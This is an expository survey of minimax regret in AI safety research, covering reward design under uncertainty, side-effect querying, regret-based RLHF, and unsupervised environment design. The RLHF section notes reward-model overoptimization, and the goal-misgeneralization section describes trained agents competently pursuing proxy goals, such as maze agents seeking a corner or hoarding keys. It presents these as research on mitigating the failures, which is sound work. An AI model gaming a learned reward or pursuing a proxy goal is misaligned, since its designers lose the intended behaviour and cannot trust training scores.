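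Their inference can't determine constants from the designer's choices, because adding the same amount to the value of every route doesn't change which behaviour is best. But a constant can change which plan is best in the worst case, as the 20 added to r2 shows. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes one remedy, which is to compare each reward with that of a fixed baseline, but the choice then depends on the baseline. If the baseline earns 5 under r1 and 2 under r2, B has the better worst-case gain (1, compared with −2 for A). If it earns 9 and 0, A does (0, compared with −3 for B). Minimax regret uses the best policy under each reward function as its baseline, which is less arbitrary but introduces menu dependence.

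A more important advantage of the worst-case approach is that it can keep a robot away from unfamiliar hazards that minimax regret would have it risk. Suppose crossing the lava earns 6 + w, going around earns 5, and the robot knows only that w lies between −10 and 10. The worst-case approach chooses going around, because crossing could earn as little as −4. Minimax regret chooses crossing, because its maximum regret is 9 (when w is −10), while the maximum regret of going around is 11 (when w is 10). This happens because minimax regret counts a missed bonus as heavily as an equal loss. If the designers cap w at zero, minimax regret also chooses going around, but the caution then comes from the designers' bounds rather than the rule itself.

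### Asking about side effects

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, use caution to choose a policy and minimax regret to choose what to ask the user. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch, and on the way it may dirty a carpet, move boxes or open doors. The robot sorts features of its surroundings into three groups: *free* features, which it knows it may change; *locked* features, which it knows it must not change; and *unknown* features. It treats every unknown feature as locked until the user says otherwise, and follows the best policy that changes no locked feature.

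The robot then works out which questions could be useful. A *dominating policy* is one that would be best for some division of the unknown features into free and locked. In the paper's example, the fastest route crosses the carpet. If the carpet is locked, the next best routes open a particular door, and some of them also move a box. No dominating policy touches the third box or the third door, so the robot never asks about them.

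The user will answer one question about at most k features. Let u(q, c) be the value of the best policy the robot could safely follow after asking about the features in q, if the features in c are actually free. The maximum regret of the question is

MR(q) = max_c max_q′ [u(q′, c) − u(q, c)],

where q′ is any other question of the same size. Suppose k = 1, a known safe route is worth −10, a route across the carpet is worth −4 and a route through the door is worth −6.

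| Regret | Only the carpet is free | Only the door is free | Both are free | Neither is free | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the carpet | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | **4** |
| Ask about the door | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Under minimax regret, the robot should ask about the carpet. If the user says no and the door was free, the robot will take the safe route and miss the 4 it could have gained by asking about the door. Someone who assigns probabilities might ask about the door instead. If the carpet has a 30 percent chance of being free and the door has a 60 percent chance, asking about the carpet gains 1.8 on average and asking about the door gains 2.4.

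Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a 6 by 6 grid with 10 randomly placed carpets, always leaving one route clear. They compared their algorithm with a greedy heuristic, which builds a question by repeatedly adding the features changed by the policy that causes the most regret. The heuristic often found the best question when k was small. It did worse than the algorithm as k grew, but the difference shrank again when the robot could ask about nearly everything. Since the comparison measured maximum regret, which their algorithm minimizes exactly, the heuristic could at most tie. In a fairer test, they gave the simulated user a fixed probability of saying that a feature was free and measured expected regret. The algorithm still did better unless that probability was close to 0 or 1.

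The locks make the robot safe, and regret only selects the question, so a crude approximation can make the question less useful but can't make the robot change a feature without permission. This is much safer than letting regret choose the policy, as the lava example shows. Safety still depends on the list of features being complete and the user's answers being right.

The method needs a safe policy to fall back on. For cases where the robot has none, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, dropped minimax regret. They gave each unknown feature a probability of being free to change, and aimed to minimize the expected number of questions needed to find a safe policy or prove that none exists. In one example, one route changes features 1 and 2, another changes features 1 and 3, and the three features have probabilities of 0.5,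 0.6 and 0.6 of being free. Asking about feature 1 first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a "no" rules out both routes. A heuristic that starts with the feature most likely to be free on the route most likely to be safe takes 2.24. Once the robot has a safe policy, it can return to the 2018 method to look for a better one.

### More policies, or more knowledge of the user

Two papers from 2026 question parts of this approach. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) consider designers who must prepare policies in advance but will learn the true model just before using them. A rescue team, for example, may train for a few possible layouts of a disaster area and survey the site on arrival. The candidate models can differ in their rewards, transition probabilities or both, and the designers can prepare only k policies.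 In the example with r1 and r2, preparing both A and B reduces regret to zero, whatever the units.

Across their benchmarks, the largest drop in regret came from adding a second policy, and in two of them it reduced regret to zero. If users can state their preferences when they use the system, preparing two or three policies may therefore help more than a long search for the best single compromise.

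Lutz and colleagues also prove that the problem is NP-hard even for a single policy (k = 1), if that policy doesn't randomize and depends only on the current situation. Their proof translates a logic puzzle into a set of MDPs, one for each clause, so that a policy has zero regret in all of them exactly when it solves the puzzle. For single policies, their exact algorithm proved its answer optimal within five minutes on 9 of 13 test problems, compared with 3 for an older integer program.

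In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people how a heart transplant system should weigh six objectives, including life years gained, survival on the waiting list and fairness to disadvantaged patients. They raise two objections to regret-based questioning. First, the method bounds regret once the questions are over, but it doesn't bound in advance how many questions will be needed. Second, a guarantee for one set of options generally doesn't carry over to another. In the earlier example, X had zero regret once the user had said that r was below 4. If a new policy that earns 2r becomes available, X's maximum regret rises to 3.

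The second objection is serious for organ allocation, where donor supply, patients and clinical practice all change. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore estimate the weights themselves, to within a chosen error, using an algorithm whose expected number of questions has a known limit. In simulations, it needed fewer questions than a version of minimax regret adapted to the same task. That comparison provides little evidence about how well minimax regret serves Regan and Boutilier's original aim, which was to avoid learning most of the reward function. For a single decision among fixed options, the main attraction of minimax regret is still that it allows questioning to stop early.

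The 26 people who completed the study answered about 40 questions each. The estimated weights then predicted 75.8 percent of their answers to ten further questions, or 80 percent excluding answers of "too close to call". Real users are less consistent than Regan and Boutilier's simulated ones, so it is risky to permanently rule out reward functions after a single answer.

### Reward models for language models

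Developers commonly train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. They fit a reward model to people's choices between responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Too much of this training raises the score but lowers the quality of the responses.

Very little work applies minimax regret to this problem. Methods are usually pessimistic instead, giving lower scores to responses whose reward is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes methods that do this by combining the scores of several reward models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) accounts for the variance of the reward estimates, and *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to give the policy low relative scores while still fitting the human data.

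*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) is the exception. In this paper, the true rewards for each prompt can differ from the learned ones by a limited total amount, and the goal is to find the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Suppose two responses have learned rewards of 2 and 1, and the total error can be at most 2. Minimax regret gives the first response with probability 3/4, for a maximum regret of 0.75. Maximizing the worst-case reward gives each response half the time, as it would if their learned rewards were equal. As the allowed error grows, the regret solution moves gradually towards an even split, while the worst-case solution jumps there as soon as the allowed error exceeds 1.

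In training, the method amounts to adding a bonus to the reward. Wang and colleagues measured the results with a separate "gold" reward model that was not used in training. Their method's score peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two standard algorithms, and 0.79 for maximizing worst-case reward. This is good evidence that minimizing regret can sacrifice less reward than pessimism does. However, the gold model only approximates human judgement, and designers still have to decide how much error to allow.

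## Training an agent on the environments where its regret is greatest

When designers know what to reward but not which environments the agent will meet, each column of the payoff table is a possible environment, or *level*. Designers can't train an agent on every level, so a person or an algorithm has to choose which ones to use.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term *unsupervised environment design* for choosing training environments automatically. The designers supply an environment with free settings, such as the positions of the walls, and a program picks the settings while the agent learns. The paper matches three ways of picking them to classical decision rules. Picking settings at random, called *domain randomization*, corresponds to Laplace's rule. Picking those where the agent scores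 lowest corresponds to maximin, and picking those where its regret is highest corresponds to minimax regret.

### Why low scores are the wrong target

Suppose an adversary can build either of two levels. In the first, walls surround the goal, so every policy earns 0. The second is a long but passable maze, where the agent averages 0.1 and the best policy earns 0.8. An adversary that minimizes the agent's payoff builds the first level, and the agent learns nothing from it. An adversary that maximizes regret builds the maze, because regret is 0.7 there and 0 in the first level. As in the recession example, a loss that no act could avoid adds nothing to regret.

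Dennis and colleagues saw the problem in a simulated hopping robot whose joints an adversary could push. Once the worst-payoff adversary reached full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

They also proved that minimax regret picks a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, under three conditions. Payoffs must divide into successes and failures, the gap between the two groups must be wider than the spread within either, and a single policy must be able to succeed on every solvable level. If success scores between 0.7 and 1 and failure scores 0, a policy that succeeds on every solvable level never has a regret above 0.3, while a policy that fails one has a regret of at least 0.7. If a slow success could score as little as 0.2, the guarantee would not hold, because failing a level that can only be solved slowly could produce less regret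 than slowly solving a level that can be solved fast.

### PAIRED, robust PLR and ACCEL

To calculate regret, the adversary needs the best possible payoff in each level, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, uses a second agent's score instead. In each round, the adversary builds a level, and the agent in training (the *protagonist*) and the second agent (the *antagonist*) each attempt it several times. PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise this number, and the protagonist learns to lower it.

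If faster solutions earn a higher reward, the adversary does best by choosing the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Levels therefore get harder as the protagonist improves, without anyone planning a curriculum.

At an equilibrium of this game, the protagonist follows a minimax regret policy, provided that the adversary and the antagonist could not do better by changing their strategies together. Not every equilibrium meets this condition. Suppose no level contains a locked door and the antagonist has never learned to open one. The adversary gains nothing by adding a door, since both agents would fail, and the antagonist gains nothing by learning to open doors that never appear. Without the condition, the protagonist is only guaranteed to do at least as well as the antagonist on every level. Training may also never reach an equilibrium.

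PAIRED still worked much better than the alternatives on difficult mazes that the agents had not seen in training. Its agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40 percent of trials and one called Maze in 18 percent. Agents trained against a worst-payoff adversary solved them in 10 and 0 percent of trials, and those trained on random levels solved neither.

Later methods mostly drop the trained level-builder. *Robust prioritized level replay* (robust PLR) keeps a store of levels. At some steps it draws new random levels, estimates the agent's regret on each, and stores those with the highest estimates. At the other steps it trains the agent on stored levels and updates their regret estimates. *ACCEL* makes small random edits, such as removing a wall, to the levels it has just used, and keeps an edited level if its estimated regret is high. According to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised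 Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026), replay methods tend to outperform trained builders, which struggle to produce varied levels.

### Goal misgeneralization

A *proxy goal* is a reward function that rewards much the same behaviour as the true goal in most training levels, but very different behaviour in some new ones. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the proxy goal. For example, a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner may learn to run to that corner and ignore cheese anywhere else.

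*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines which training objectives allow this. A level is *revealing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best true return. In every other level, any policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. Revealing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. V(π; Λ) is policy π's average true return on a mix of levels Λ, with returns between 0 and 1, and G(π; Λ) is its average regret.

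Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average return on a fixed mix and stops within some small ε of the optimum. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and satisfies both

V(π; Λ_train) ≥ max_π′ V(π′; Λ_train) − ε

and

V(π; Λ_deploy) < max_π′ V(π′; Λ_deploy) − βC.

In words, if revealing levels are rare enough, an agent with the wrong goal can pass for a well-trained one.

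The second theorem concerns training that comes within ε of the lowest possible maximum regret. Every policy that satisfies

max_Λ G(π; Λ) ≤ min_π′ max_Λ G(π′; Λ) + ε

also satisfies

V(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ max_π′ V(π′; Λ_deploy) − ε,

whatever mix of levels deployment brings. The proof is short. The agent can see the whole level, so a single policy can act optimally in all of them, and the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε everywhere. The converse holds too: any policy that stays within ε of the best return under *every* mix must be within ε of minimax regret.

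Suppose 1 percent of training levels are revealing, and the mouse earns nothing on them. Its average return is only 0.01 below the optimum, but its maximum regret is 1. Training that stops once average return is within 0.01 of the optimum can therefore produce this mouse, which would earn nothing if every level in deployment were revealing. Training that continues until maximum regret falls to 0.01 rules this mouse out.

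The first theorem shows that a bad policy can pass, but not that training will find one. The comparison is also a little unfair, because a maximum regret of 0.01 is much harder to reach than an average shortfall of 0.01. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three families of mazes to test whether real methods get close enough.

| Maze | Usual training level | Revealing level | Revealing share that ordinary training needed |
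|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

In Keys and Chests, an agent earns a reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. An agent trained where keys are scarce may keep hoarding them when chests are scarce instead.

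Below those shares, agents trained on randomly drawn levels still did well on the usual levels. On revealing levels, they went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use, so they had kept their skills but were pursuing the wrong goal.

Robust PLR and ACCEL drew levels from the same mixes, but usually had the agent practise on a higher share of revealing levels than the mix contained. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method succeeded when 1 percent of the levels in the mix were revealing. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three mazes at every positive share tested, down to 0.001 percent, or one level in 100,000. The regret-based methods took about twice as long to run as ordinary training.

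That last result depended on a program that could compute the best possible return in each maze. In Keys and Chests, the program compared 21,600 collection orders for each level. Designers rarely have such a program for a task that they need a learning agent to solve.

### Where regret-based training fails

**Biased estimates.** Without such a program, Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated regret by subtracting the agent's current average return on a level from the highest return it had ever achieved there. Suppose the agent could open three chests on a level, but it has never opened more than one and now averages one. At one point per chest, its true regret is 2 and its estimated regret is 0. The agent is especially unlikely to get a high return by luck when chests are scarce, so the estimate is worst on the levels that matter. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse in Keys and Chests than ordinary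 training. The failure was visible during training because the adversary no longer picked revealing levels more often than chance. Designers who don't know which levels are revealing can't detect the failure this way, but they can have a stronger solver attempt a sample of levels and compare its scores with the estimates.

Robust PLR can only replay levels it has already sampled, so it fails if the sampler never produces a revealing level. The main version of ACCEL could make more revealing levels from an existing one but could not turn an ordinary level into one, because its edits never moved the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could move it, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even with no revealing levels in the original mix. If neither the sampler nor the edits can produce revealing levels, the failure appears only in tests on levels from another source. One such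 test, which moved the cheese around a single maze, found blind spots in some of the trained agents.

**Stalled learning.** The second theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole level. When it can't, learning can stall, and *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. In a T-shaped maze, the goal is down one arm, but the agent can't tell which. The reward is 1 for the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one, so the best the agent can do is guess, which averages 0 and leaves a regret of 1. In ordinary mazes the reward is at most 0.9, so regret never exceeds 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps choosing T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, even though the agent could still reduce its regret on ordinary mazes.

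Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended their theorem to this case, with a weaker bound. The agent's return can fall short by up to ε plus the difference between the unavoidable regret of the worst mix of levels and that of the deployment mix. If the worst levels are T-mazes and deployment consists of ordinary mazes that one policy can solve, the difference is 1. The maximum return in the ordinary mazes is 0.9, so the bound gives no guarantee about the agent's performance in them.

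Beukman and colleagues address this by solving the game in stages. Once the agent reaches the lowest possible maximum regret, they freeze its behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels the adversary chose. They then play the game again on the remaining levels, and repeat. Each stage keeps the original bound on regret and can't worsen the highest regret among the levels that remain. In one test, the agent had to find the right lever among 64, with payoffs ten times larger when the level hid the answer. Robust PLR trained the agent almost entirely on levels that hid the answer, and the agent failed even when the answer was visible. An agent trained in stages guessed equally well on the levels that hid the answer and was perfect on the others.

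The method has to know which situations can arise on which levels. Its inventors designed their experiments to provoke stalling, and they acknowledge that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because crude estimates of regret make it less likely. Better estimates could therefore make it more common. A telltale sign of stalling is that the adversary keeps choosing the same levels while the regret on them stays flat.

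Both theorems take the true goal as given, and the experiments gave the correct reward even in the rarest levels. If the designers had instead rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, because the cheese had always been there, a corner-seeking mouse would have had zero regret in every maze. An adversary would have found no maze with regret to exploit, and every training statistic would have looked excellent. Regret-based training helps an agent learn the reward function it receives. If the designers are uncertain about that function, they need the methods of the previous section.

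### Regret or learnability?

In *No Regrets* (2024), Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues argue that the usual regret estimates hardly measure regret. They collected 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved, and compared two standard estimates with the agent's success rate on each level. One estimate rose slightly with success, and the other was so noisy that it ranked mastered levels alongside useful ones. Agents were spending much of their training on levels they could already solve.

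Rutherford and colleagues instead select levels by *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Learnability is highest at p = 0.5 and zero for levels the agent always or never solves. The method tests the current agent on thousands of random levels, keeps the most learnable, and trains the agent on a mixture of these and new random levels. It beat robust PLR, ACCEL and training on random levels in four domains. They also found that true regret works well where they could compute it, so their criticism applies to the estimates of regret.

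Regret and learnability are more closely related than the dispute suggests. If the reward is 1 for solving a level and 0 for failing, and the agent's success rate is p, then regret on a solvable level is 1 − p and learnability is regret multiplied by p. The measures differ most on solvable levels that the agent never solves, where regret is 1 and learnability is 0. Giving these levels no weight makes sense if they are simply too hard for now. But a mouse that always runs to the corner also has a success rate near zero when the cheese is elsewhere, so choosing levels by learnability could leave out the ones that would correct its goal. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization as of 2025.

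Two papers from early 2026 give each side some support. Mead and colleagues estimate regret by comparing the best position the agent reached during an attempt, according to its own value estimates, with how things then turned out. In mazes where some goals lie behind a locked door and the agent must first find a key, robust PLR with this estimate did far better than with the older ones, and selection by learnability did poorly. However, their score is zero for any level the agent has never solved. This guards against unsolvable levels, but it also means that the score, like learnability, misses levels the agent could learn to solve but hasn't yet. They got their best results by also building each level as the agent explores it, which makes training take about four times as long. All the tests used small grid mazes.

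*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) uses learnability in a much richer setting, the survival game Craftax. A language model writes new levels for the agent as program code, building on earlier levels selected for their learnability. The agent's average return was 48.55, compared with 41.59 for the best baseline, which used no curriculum. Selecting the earlier levels at random still gave 46.44, so learnability accounts for about 2 of the 7 points gained. Learnability mattered more late in the game, where random selection cut the success rate against one enemy from 14.7 to 0.6 percent. The paper did not test regret in place of learnability, so its results are better evidence for using a language model to write levels than for choosing learnability over regret.

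They also point out that learnability can be misleading when success depends on chance. In the T-maze, for example, guessing succeeds half the time, so the maze's learnability stays at the maximum forever. They suggest also measuring whether the success rate is changing, which would identify such levels under either measure.

On this evidence, designers should use true regret when they can compute the best return. When they can't, learnability is a reasonable choice if each attempt either succeeds or fails, but they should separately test the agent on solvable levels that it never solves.

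### Choosing training prompts for a language model

When developers train a language model with a reward model, each prompt corresponds to a level. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses regret to choose prompts in a method called *eva*. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. The estimated regret is the best score minus the average if training uses fresh responses, or the best minus the worst if the responses were collected beforehand. A "creator" then samples prompts in proportion to their estimated regret and rewrites them into new ones, and the model trains on the results.

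This estimate measures the spread among the model's own answers rather than their distance from the best possible answer. If every response scores 2 and a perfect one would score 9, the estimated regret is 0. The estimate is similar to the one that gave ACCEL misleading scores in Keys and Chests, and it also favours prompts that the model already answers well some of the time.

Ye and colleagues tested eva on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, and measured the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts. Adding eva raised the win rate from 51.6 to 60.1 percent with the DPO training algorithm and from 52.6 to 62.4 percent with RLOO.

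Choosing prompts by estimated regret accounted for only 2.6 points of eva's 8.5-point gain in the DPO experiments, since rewriting prompts chosen uniformly at random reached 57.5 percent. Favouring prompts with low estimated regret reached just 52.3 percent, which suggests that the measure does help identify useful prompts. A further round of training on new, mostly human-written prompts reached 59.8 percent, about the same as eva, which doesn't require collecting new prompts. On AlpacaEval, another test of following instructions, eva's gain with DPO was only about a third of a point.

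Mitsides and colleagues' system also uses a language model to create tasks for a learner, but it replaces estimated regret with learnability and trains a separate game-playing agent.

Ye and colleagues assume that the reward model is correct and keep it fixed. They warn that eva can generate prompts unlike those the reward model was trained on, and suggest retraining the reward model during the process. The risk is greater than with a fixed set of prompts. If a scoring error separates one response from the rest, it also raises the estimated regret, and the creator then produces more prompts of that kind.
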